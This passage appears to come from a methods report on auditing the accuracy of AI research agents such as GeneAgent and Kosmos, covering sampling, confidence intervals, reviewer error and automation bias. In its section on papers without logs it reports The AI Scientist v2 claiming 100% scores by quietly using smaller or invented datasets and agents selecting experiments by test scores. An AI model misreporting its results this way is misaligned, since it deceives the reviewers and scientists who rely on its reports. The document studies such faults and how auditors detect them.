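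The mix of labels matters because a verifier may be better at one kind of verdict than another. Correcting for it requires calculating accuracy separately for each label, then weighting by that label's share of the whole benchmark. Excluding claims without a decision, those shares are 90.3% supported, 1.1% partially supported and 8.6% refuted. The paper's main results do not break the ten errors down by label, but the extreme cases show how much the weighted accuracy could vary.

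| If all ten errors were among | Accuracy for that label in the sample | Accuracy over all decided claims |
|---|---|---|
| the 88 supported claims | 78 of 88 (89%) | 90% |
| the 28 refuted claims | 18 of 28 (64%) | 97% |
| the 15 partially supported claims | 5 of 15 (33%) | 99% |

The overall figure could therefore be anywhere from 90% to 99% before any allowance for chance.

The middle column matters more to a user than overall accuracy, because a wrong refutation can lead GeneAgent to change a true claim. In the second row, 36% of the refutations are wrong, which would be a serious problem in a system that modified its output for 703 gene sets after such verdicts. Yet the accuracy over all decided claims would be 97%, the second-highest in the table. The verifier in the cardiology audit showed the same pattern.

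A sample of 28 refutations also gives only a rough estimate of how often refutations are correct. If 18 of them were correct, the Wilson interval would run from 46% to 79%. If all 28 were correct, it would run from 88% to 100%. A reader can't tell which interval applies without knowing how many of the errors were among the refutations.

### Correct verdicts on incomplete evidence

The annotators based their judgements on the evidence in GeneAgent's report and did not have to find out independently what the genes do. A verdict could therefore count as correct even if the database had returned the wrong records.

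An example from the preprint's error analysis shows the difference. One gene set contained AKT1, CTNNB1, EGFR, EGF, NF2 and PTEN, and its reference name was the negative regulation of EGFR, a receptor for growth signals. GPT-4's first answer, "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation", was close. The databases returned terms such as endometrial cancer, prostate cancer, breast cancer and pathways in embryonic stem cells. GeneAgent rejected the name as not directly supported by the data and changed it to "Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation", which lowered the similarity to the reference name from 0.739 to 0.470.

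Wang and colleagues list this as an incorrect refutation. But none of the returned terms mentions EGFR signalling, so an annotator who followed the rules of the human check could reasonably have marked the verdict as correct. This kind of audit cannot detect an error that starts with the choice of database.

This kind of review can catch errors in interpreting the evidence. In another example, GeneAgent checked whether the genes DDC, TH and SCN2B all contribute to making catecholamines, a group of signalling molecules that includes dopamine. It labelled the claim supported, although SCN2B was absent from the relevant pathways in its own report. An annotator comparing the verdict with the report should notice the contradiction at once. The 92% is best read as the rate at which GeneAgent interprets its evidence correctly. The share of its verdicts that agree with the biology is probably lower,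 because a correct verdict usually also requires the databases to return the right facts. GeneAgent may occasionally reach a correct verdict by misinterpreting bad evidence, but that should be rare.

The choice of gene sets also limits how widely the result applies. All ten came from NeST, the collection of protein groups in human cancers, which supplied only 50 of the benchmark's 1,106 gene sets. A typical NeST set has 19 genes, compared with 48 for Gene Ontology and 112 for MSigDB. Confidence intervals account for chance in drawing ten sets from NeST, but they do not cover the other two sources, from which the researchers drew no sets.

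The databases available to the verifier also differed. Wang and colleagues withheld g:Profiler for the Gene Ontology sets but describe no such restriction for NeST. The reviewed verdicts therefore came from GeneAgent with all its tools, while 90% of the benchmark's gene sets went through a reduced version. A laboratory would normally have all the tools, so the NeST sets are closer to ordinary use in this respect, but they are a poor guide to how many of the benchmark's other verdicts were right.

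### When a review finds no errors

A checker who reviews 30 claims and finds nothing wrong may be tempted to report an error rate of zero. If the true error rate is *p* and the claims are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate still compatible with a clean sample, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is

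*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of *n* claims, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is about 10% for 30 claims, 3% for 100, and 1% for 300. Finding a single error raises it to roughly 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 claims.

The same calculation gives the sample size needed to find a rare fault. Suppose an agent invents a reference in 1% of its claims. The chance that n independent claims contain no invented reference is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A checker therefore needs to review 299 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented reference. Measuring how often the fault occurs takes many more, because one or two cases give only a very rough rate.

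A review of GeneAgent's 132 claims would have a 27% chance of missing a fault that affects one claim in 100, even if the claims were all independent. The chance of missing a fault is much higher when it affects whole gene sets. For example, GeneAgent might confuse a gene's symbol with an older name for a different gene and get every verdict in that set wrong. If this happened in one gene set out of 100, a sample of ten sets would miss it about 90% of the time, however many claims reviewers checked in each. A 95% chance of catching it would require a sample of 299 gene sets.

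When clustering is less extreme, the number of claims needed is roughly the number needed if claims were independent, multiplied by the design effect. With 13.2 claims per set, the checker would need about 660 claims at ρ = 0.1 and about 1,400 at ρ = 0.3.

The rule of three also applies to parts of a sample. If none of GeneAgent's ten errors fell among the 28 refuted claims, up to about 10% of its refutations could still be wrong. For the 88 supported claims, the limit would be about 3% if none of the errors fell there. The two labels can't both have had many errors, since there were only ten in total, but the review is too small to show that either kind of verdict is nearly always right.

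### Three reports from Kosmos

The same questions apply to an audit of a whole research agent. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The researchers extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them, who found 79.4% accurate.

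The reviewers had a harder task than GeneAgent's annotators. They had to check statements based on data analysis by attempting the analysis themselves, without Kosmos's code, and statements from the literature by searching for evidence without looking at the papers Kosmos had cited. In one case, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and the proportion of certain fats. The reviewer found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Comparing the statement with Kosmos's own output might not have revealed this.

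The audit therefore comes closer to measuring truth than GeneAgent's does, but it does not test Kosmos's citations. A reviewer who found a good supporting paper could rate a statement accurate even if the paper Kosmos cited was irrelevant.

The paper gives percentages for three types of statement. The counts in the table are the ones that fit these percentages and add up to 81 accurate statements out of 102. The Wilson intervals treat the statements as independent.

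| Type of statement | Accurate | Counts that fit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

Clustering is a bigger problem here because the 102 statements came from only three reports, an average of 34 each. The design effect is 1 + 33ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the 102 statements are equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and the interval for overall accuracy widens to between 60% and 91%. At ρ = 0.3, the interval is 47% to 94%. Three reports are also too few to estimate ρ with any confidence.

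Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports "representative" but do not say they were chosen at random. According to the instructions for reviewers, the statements within each report were a random sample, which supports conclusions about that report. Whether those conclusions extend to other Kosmos reports depends on how the researchers chose these three, and no formula can correct for that choice.

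Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of statements. Just over half of the 102 concerned data analysis, the type on which Kosmos did best. If interpretations made up half of a report and the other two types a quarter each, overall accuracy would be 71% at the same rates. Kosmos was 28 percentage points more accurate on data analysis than on interpretation. That gap is probably real, but even if the statements were independent, the sample has so few interpretations that the gap could be anything from about 5 to 50 points.

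Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* states that "79.4% of its conclusions are accurate". The audit covered statements of all kinds, mostly individual results or facts from the literature. Most readers would take a conclusion to be something like a proposed mechanism for a disease, which combines several of these. Such conclusions are closer to the interpretations in the audit, of which 57.9% were accurate. A scientist deciding whether to base an experiment on a Kosmos report should use this lower figure and take its wide interval into account.

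"Accurate" had a different meaning for interpretations. The reviewers had to assume that the results given as context were correct and judge only whether the interpretation was a reasonable inference from them, so an interpretation of a wrong result could pass. On the other hand, they marked a literature statement as refuted if they found no support for it, so some "refuted" statements may have been unverifiable rather than false.

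Reviewers could also answer "unsure" at first. The researchers then checked each of these answers, and if the statement was malformed or lacked information, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This keeps the sample complete, but an ordinary reader has only the original wording. The paper's description of the method does not state how many statements were clarified. If many were, the 79.4% applies to an edited version of the reports.

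Kosmos's developers also tested individual findings by repetition. In one finding, levels of certain proteins in the material around brain cells appeared to fall faster after a certain stage in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers gave this claim and the original dataset to Kosmos's data analysis agent five times, and all five runs supported it. Even if the runs had been independent, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. They were far from independent, because the same agent analysed the same data each time and its instructions already included the expected answer. Five further runs on a public dataset from other samples of brain cells all supported the broader finding that these proteins decline. This is stronger evidence than the original five runs because the data were new.

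## How far expert judgement can serve as the standard

The intervals in the previous section are calculated as if the reviewers' labels were correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of true claims. If they checked 100,000 claims from an agent that never made a mistake, they would report an error rate of about 5%, with a very narrow interval around it. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the reviewers' mistakes.

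### When two reviewers agree

GeneAgent's two annotators gave the same judgement on 124 of 132 verdicts (94%). Reviewers who call almost everything correct will agree most of the time even if they pick out different errors. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own totals of "correct" and "incorrect" labels but assigned them to claims at random.

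The table shows three invented ways in which two reviewers, A and B, could agree on 124 of 132 claims.

| Both say "incorrect" | Only A says "incorrect" | Only B says "incorrect" | Both say "correct" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 94% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 124 | 94% | −0.03 |
| 62 | 4 | 4 | 62 | 94% | 0.88 |

In the first row, each reviewer labels 8 of the 132 claims incorrect. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say "incorrect" about 0.4% of the time and "correct" about 88.2% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.886. Kappa is then (0.939 − 0.886)/(1 − 0.886), or about 0.47, which is moderate agreement on a common scale. In the second row, the reviewers agree slightly less often than chance would predict, and their lists of the agent's errors have no claims in common.

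In the third row, the reviewers also disagree on eight claims, but half the claims are incorrect, so chance agreement is only 50%. A low kappa therefore doesn't always mean the reviewers were careless, and kappa values are hard to compare between an audit with few errors and one with many. The four counts are more informative than either summary.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the reviewers are right. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If they learned the subject from the same outdated textbook and miss the same claims, both will accept 20%, and their agreement will look excellent. Giving both reviewers the same fetched evidence, as in the GeneAgent review, creates a similar risk.

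Biomedical experts can disagree far more than GeneAgent's annotators did. In the study by Huang, Dai and colleagues, five clinicians confirmed a factual error in only 38% of the sentences that clinicians had earlier marked as wrong. Some of the other sentences may have been misleading or badly worded without being false, so disagreement about facts may not explain the whole gap. Experts can also disagree about definitions, as in the dispute over the term "orthostatic hypotension".

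The cardiology audit is less informative on this point because it had only one clinical expert. She changed few of the labels she checked, which could mean that the labels were good or that she tended to accept the ones she was given.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers sometimes reject good citations and accept bad ones. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology who assessed whether a cited passage supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. Some judges marked a good citation as bad because they overlooked support in the middle or at the end of the passage. Others accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they relied on what they already knew about the topic.

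If a checker knows how often such mistakes happen, a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen correction, can remove their average effect. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For claims, sensitivity is the reviewer's recall, and specificity is the share of true claims that the reviewer accepts. If *p* is the true share of false claims, the reviewer will mark this share as false:

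observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the errors the reviewer catches and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose reviewers mark 8% of claims as false, and that they catch 90% of false claims (sensitivity) and accept 95% of true ones (specificity). The true rate of false claims is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. Among 1,000 claims, about 35 would be false, and the reviewers would catch 32 of them. They would also reject 48 of the 965 true claims, so most of the 80 claims they marked as false would be true.

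The result depends heavily on specificity, as the table shows for the same observed rate of 8%.

| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 90% | True rate if sensitivity is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| 98% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 92% | 0% | 0% |

If reviewers never reject a true claim, the observed 8% is too low because they still miss some false ones. At a specificity of 92%, false alarms alone would explain all the rejections. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, so either the assumed specificity is too low or chance has distorted the sample.

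A checker can estimate both figures by mixing claims with known answers into the review without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The share of planted errors they catch estimates sensitivity, and the share of known true claims they accept estimates specificity. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 planted errors and accept 95 of 100 true claims. Across the Wilson interval for sensitivity, 79% to 96%, the corrected rate varies only between 3.3% and 4.1%. Across the interval for specificity, 89% to 98%, it varies between 0% and 6.6%. When few claims are false, the known true claims matter more to the estimate than the planted errors do.

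The errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the agent's own. Reviewers will catch an absurd statement more easily than a threshold of 175 where the guideline gives 170, so a test full of absurd statements overstates the reviewers' sensitivity and makes the corrected error rate too low. The claims labelled true in the test also have to be true. If one is false and a reviewer rejects it, that correct rejection counts as a false alarm, which also lowers the corrected rate.

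### Seeing the machine's verdict first

A reviewer's sensitivity and specificity may change with what is on the screen. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Researchers usually call this automation bias when the answer comes from a computer.

The clearest biomedical evidence comes from medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

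| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The experiment also used a simulated product with a high error rate, so the percentages don't apply directly to hospitals. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

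*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. Some of the scans came with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience may protect reviewers better in some tasks than in others, though nine readers are too few to establish how much. Even without AI, the very experienced readers found something suspicious in 11 of their 30 readings, so their judgement was an imperfect standard.

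A wrong suggestion can change a reviewer's conclusion even when the reviewer gets the facts right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had assigned to the correct risk category, they still changed the recommended next step to follow the wrong estimate. Someone reviewing an agent's report might similarly judge each result correctly and then accept an unsupported conclusion.

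Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, did so despite such a warning. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor safeguard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output, and when they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

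Checking a written claim differs from reading a scan because the reviewer can look for the relevant sentence. The closest evidence comes from Thakur and colleagues, though their topics were general web searches. Judges who labelled citations without seeing GPT-4o's label chose the same one for 56% of 6,742 citations. For another 4,165 citations, the judges were shown GPT-4o's label and agreed with it 72% of the time.

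Anchoring probably caused some of this increase, but the study can't show how much. The two groups of citations came from different sets of topics (22 and 14), which may have differed in difficulty. Judges who saw GPT-4o's label may also have noticed support they would otherwise have missed. To examine this, Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge review 537 disputed citations without seeing either label. For citations that the first judges had labelled from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases, with the first judge in 31%, and with neither in the rest.

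Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result does show that a person's judgement should not automatically override a model's. However, a single person settled the disagreements, and no one rechecked the citations on which the first judge and GPT-4o agreed, though both could have been wrong.

GeneAgent's annotators could see its verdicts as they worked, so anchoring may have raised the 92% figure. Masimov and colleagues blinded their expert's review of accepted claims to avoid this problem, but they do not describe her earlier check of candidate hallucinations as blind.

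### A paper without its logs

Reviewers can also fail because they lack the evidence they need. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested how much the records behind an AI-written paper help an auditor find faults in it. The papers came from two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The agents worked on a newly invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so they could not have learned the answers in training.

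In one study, a language model acting as auditor judged whether a paper had a given fault. It was right in 53.7% of cases when it saw only the manuscript, little better than a coin toss, and in 81.5% when it also saw the agents' logs and code. The study doesn't measure how well people would have done, though a person would also find it hard to detect a fault that leaves no trace in the manuscript.

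A manuscript can hide how an agent got its results. In one experiment, researchers secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a legitimate method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, having used a smaller dataset or made up a new one. Its papers did not always disclose this, so a reviewer with only the paper could mistake the score for an excellent result.

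Both agents also tended to use the final test scores to choose which experiment to report, though these scores should play no part in the choice. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, leaving the training and validation results unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the experiment with the worst training and validation results, but after the reversal it did so 49% of the time. A reviewer cannot detect this problem from a paper that describes only the chosen experiment.

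In a preprint, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) report lower overall figures, 51.4% and 74.0%, but break them down by fault. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor and 200 examples for each fault, half with the fault and half without.

| Fault | How it arose | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | Agents' own behaviour | 57.5% | 72.5% |
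| Choosing results by their test scores | Agents' own behaviour | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Training on test data | Planted | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing a measure of success | Planted | 49.0% | 73.5% |

Logs and code helped with every fault, but about twice as much with the planted faults as with the agents' own. To plant the test-data fault, the researchers changed the code and logs, where an auditor with full access would look. The gain for the agents' own faults, about 16 percentage points, is probably a better guide to ordinary use. The auditor also had specific rules for detecting each fault, and might do worse on faults that no one had described to it.

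The test included papers with known faults and papers without them, so it provides the figures needed for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Given only the paper, the preprint's auditor flagged 47.0% of the faulty examples and 44.3% of the sound ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is only 0.027. A change of one percentage point in the share of papers flagged would therefore move the corrected rate by about 37 points, and no sample size would make such an auditor useful.

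With logs and code, the auditor flagged 78.3% of faulty examples and 30.0% of sound ones, so the correction can be used to estimate an overall rate. A flag is still a poor basis for accusing anyone. If 10 papers in 100 had a given fault, the auditor would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 without it.

An auditor with full records can still miss invalid results. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two automated auditors examined attempts to reproduce published results, looking for those that had reached the right number in an invalid way. Measured against reference labels from two people who had checked 818 outcomes, the auditor based on Codex had a recall of 79.5% and the one based on Claude 61.5%, although both could inspect the same material. These figures leave out any invalid results that the two people missed.

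### Why experts are still needed

Another language model could check the work instead of an expert, but its mistakes may resemble those of the model it is checking. Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1, which comes from a different developer than GPT-4o, label the disputed citations that the first judges had labelled from scratch. Its labels had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o's and −0.20 with the human judges'. Both models used "partial support" for about half of the disputed citations and rarely used "no support". If both models tend to report some support whether or not it exists, their agreement is weak evidence of support.

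Experts also find faults after automated checks have finished. In the cardiology study, a language model drafted the questions, and a program checked that they were answerable and that their numbers matched the guidelines. The clinical expert then corrected 40 of the 160 questions. In a blind review, she also found two errors among 89 accepted claims that both models had passed. Without a human audit, Masimov and colleagues would have counted 606 hallucinations in the first drafts instead of 284.

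Result files are a better standard than expert opinion for checking reported numbers, as are literature indexes for checking references. Experts are most useful for judging whether a study's design supports its conclusion or whether a finding in mice applies to patients. Experts can reasonably disagree about such questions, so an audit should report each expert's judgement as well as the final label.

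## Planning an audit that can answer its question

A laboratory cannot learn how many errors remain in its agent's reports by reviewing only the claims its verifier flagged, however good the reviewers are. The auditor therefore has to decide what to measure before sampling any claims.

### Choosing the quantity

Each of the three most useful quantities needs a different sample.

| Quantity | Claims to sample | Decision it informs |
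|---|---|---|
| Error rate of final outputs | All claims in finished reports, after any rewriting | How far to rely on the reports |
| Verifier precision | Claims the verifier flagged | Whether a model can safely rewrite flagged claims without a person |
| Miss rate | Claims the verifier accepted | Whether accepted claims need another check |

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, someone who reviewed only the 88 flagged claims would find a precision of 45%. Of the other 912 claims, 10 were false, so the verifier's recall was 80%. If 200 of them had been false, recall would have been 17%, but the review would have given the same result.

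*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of error rates that remain possible after a partial review. After a review of the 88 flagged claims, the overall share of false claims could be anywhere from 4%, if every unreviewed claim is true, to 95%, if every one is false. Reviewing a random sample of accepted claims narrows this range, which is why Masimov and colleagues added a blind review of accepted claims to their audit of flags. Estimating recall requires samples of both flagged and accepted claims.

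### How many claims to review

If the auditor expects an error rate *p* and wants a 95% margin of plus or minus *d*, the number of independent claims to review is

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)·(1.96/*d*)².

If the expected error rate is 10%, an audit needs 139 claims for a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 865 for a margin of 2 points. A small pilot review can provide the expected rate, *p*. Without a pilot, the cautious choice is to assume *p* = 50%, which gives the largest sample, 385 claims for a margin of 5 points.

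The miss rate usually takes the largest sample to measure. For a verifier with a precision near 50%, checking 97 flagged claims gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which is enough to show that many flags are false alarms. That margin would be useless for a miss rate of 3%, and reducing it to 1 point takes 1,118 accepted claims.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is good enough for planning. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the final result should have a Wilson interval. For example, 14 errors in 139 claims give a Wilson interval from 6.1% to 16.2%, which is about as wide as planned but extends further above the observed 10% than below it.

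Someone checking a single report can sample fewer claims, because the sample is a large part of the whole. If the report contains *N* claims, the required sample falls from *n* to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*). For a report with 300 claims, 96 are enough instead of 139. The result then applies only to that report, not to the agent's next one.

### A few claims from many outputs

These numbers have to be multiplied by the design effect, which accounts for the similarity between claims from the same output. The table shows the samples needed to match 139 independent claims if the similarity ρ is 0.1.

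| Claims reviewed per output | Design effect | Claims to review | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 139 | 139 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 195 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 265 | 27 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 404 | 21 |

One claim per output keeps the number of claims lowest, but the reviewer has to get to know a new report each time. Suppose that takes 20 minutes and each claim then takes 10. The audit would take about 70 hours with one claim per output, 46 hours with five and 74 hours with twenty. If *C* is the time to get to know an output and *c* the time per claim, the cheapest number per output is

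*m* = √[(*C*/*c*)·(1 − ρ)/ρ],

or about four in this example. Stronger similarity lowers it further.

Similarity can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions came from each rule and the similarity was about 0.90. Accounting for this similarity widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study measured claims in biomedical reports, so a laboratory should estimate ρ from its own pilot.

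### Reviewing suspicious claims more heavily

An auditor can divide claims into groups, called strata, using signs that a claim is more likely to be false, such as disagreement between two verifiers, and then review a larger share of the suspicious groups. Another sign is the number of retrieval settings under which a claim is flagged. In the cardiology audit, claims flagged under only one of the four settings were true hallucinations 26% of the time, less than half the rate for claims flagged under all four.

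Suppose an agent has produced 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 look suspicious. Reviewers check 100 claims chosen at random from each group and find 30 errors among the suspicious claims and 2 among the others. The raw error rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%. But suspicious claims make up half the sample and only a tenth of the output. Weighting each group by its true share gives

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%,

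or about 480 false claims. The raw rate is more than three times too high.

How the claims are divided between the groups also affects precision. The next table compares four ways to choose 200 claims when the true rates are 30% and 2%.

| Design | Suspicious claims reviewed | Other claims reviewed | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 180 | 3.0 |
| In proportion to group size | 20 | 180 | 2.7 |
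| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 2.6 |
| Best division for the overall rate | 53 | 147 | 2.4 |

Favouring suspicious claims improves precision only modestly. The stronger reason to do it is that reviewers find 32 errors instead of about 10, which gives them far more examples for working out what goes wrong. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 9,000 ordinary claims. Two errors in a sample of 100 give a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 7.0%, so this group could contain about 50 to 630 false claims.

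Reviewing the same number of answers from each group can also make an estimate worse. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviewed answers, the estimate's typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of reviews and 2.5 points when reviews were proportional to group size. A simple random sample, with no grouping, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal numbers did worst because most answers fell into a few confidence levels, so too many reviews went to nearly empty groups. The weighted estimate was still right on average, even though the model's stated confidence was often wrong, because it requires only that each answer's group is known and that sampling within each group is random.

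The best division depends on error rates that nobody knows beforehand. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, lets an auditor adjust the division using pilot data, but not using the results of the final audit.

### Adding the verifier's labels to the estimate

A verifier can label every claim cheaply, while people can review only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The method starts from the verifier's result for all claims and subtracts the verifier's average error, measured on the claims that people reviewed:

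estimate = share flagged among all claims − (share flagged in the sample − share false in the sample)

Suppose a verifier has labelled 100,000 claims and flagged 8% of them as false. People then review 200 claims chosen at random, of which the verifier had flagged 16 (8%). They find that 12 of the 200 are false (6%). Ten of those 12 were flagged, so the verifier's precision is 10/16, or 63%. In this sample, the verifier's rate is 2 percentage points higher than the reviewers' rate. Subtracting those 2 points from the verifier's 8% for all 100,000 claims gives an estimate of 6%, the same as from the human labels alone.

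The verifier's labels change the estimate when the sample is unrepresentative. If 20 of the 200 sampled claims had been flagged and 14 had been false, the human labels alone would give an estimate of 7%. But the verifier would have flagged 10% of the sample, compared with 8% of all claims, so the combined estimate would be 8% − (10% − 7%) = 5%.

The gain depends on how often the verifier and the reviewers disagree. With the human labels alone, the variance of the estimate (how much it would vary from sample to sample) is 0.06 × 0.94/200, or 0.0564/200. Using the verifier's labels as well replaces 0.0564 with the variance of the difference between the two labels. They disagree on 8 of the 200 claims (6 false alarms and 2 misses), so this variance is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396. The variance of the estimate therefore falls by about 30%, and the margin shrinks from 3.3 to 2.8 points.

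A weaker verifier makes the estimate worse. With a precision of 47%, as in the cardiology audit, and the same shares of flagged and false claims, the variance rises by 14%. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the verifier's labels an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = share false in the sample + λ × (share flagged among all claims − share flagged in the sample)

The verifier has no influence at λ = 0, and λ = 1 gives the original method. In the example, the best weight for the weaker verifier is about 0.45, which reduces the variance by 26% compared with human labels alone. For the better verifier, the best weight is about 0.61, and the reduction is 49%.

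These percentages are the squared correlations between the verifier's labels and the reviewers'. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the squared correlation is also roughly the share of human reviews saved when comparing translation systems. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives the minimum number of human reviews still needed. If an audit would need 200 human reviews without a verifier, it would still need at least about 102 with the better verifier or 149 with the weaker one, however many verifier labels it used.

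The PPI++ paper describes the tuned method as essentially never worse than human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee holds only for large samples, because the auditor has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 reviewed claims and 0.07 with 200. The correlations in the example, 0.51 and 0.70, exceed both thresholds, but true-or-false labels do not follow a bell curve, and 12 false claims are few for estimating a weight. Using the same labels for the weight and the estimate also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend setting the weight on one half of the sample and estimating the error rate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

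When the verifier only flags or accepts claims, the auditor can get nearly all of this benefit more simply by calculating the error rate separately for flagged and accepted claims in the sample, then weighting each rate by that group's share of all claims. This is the same arithmetic as the tuned method. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the verifier gives a graded score.

Another approach is to measure the verifier's own error rates and correct its overall result with the Rogan-Gladen formula, but this often takes more human labels than it saves. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model with a verifier on one set of questions, and only 6 needed fewer human labels than a direct audit, even under ideal conditions. On a second set, with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken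 four times as many human labels as a direct audit. Its high accuracy was weak evidence that it could spot errors, because most of GPT-5.5's answers were right.

### Rules for the review

An error rate counts a misspelled gene name and a tenfold overdose equally, so reviewers need severity classes with written definitions. One possible set is errors that would change a decision, errors that mislead without changing a decision, and errors of wording. These classes are separate from types of error, because errors of the same type can differ in severity. Masimov and colleagues called invented references to the guideline the most dangerous type, but a wrong number could be harmless or fatal depending on what it measures.

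Severe errors need their own sample-size calculation. If 200 claims contain one severe error, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 2.8%.

Two people should judge each claim independently and without seeing the verifier's label. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two raters labelled 60 answers without knowing an automated judge's decisions, and a further step resolved their eight disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 50 answers and wrongly rejected the other ten. Because one answer had been labelled with outside AI help, the paper also reports the result without it, 49 out of 59. If the review also includes planted errors and known true claims, the auditor has to leave them out of the agent's error rate.

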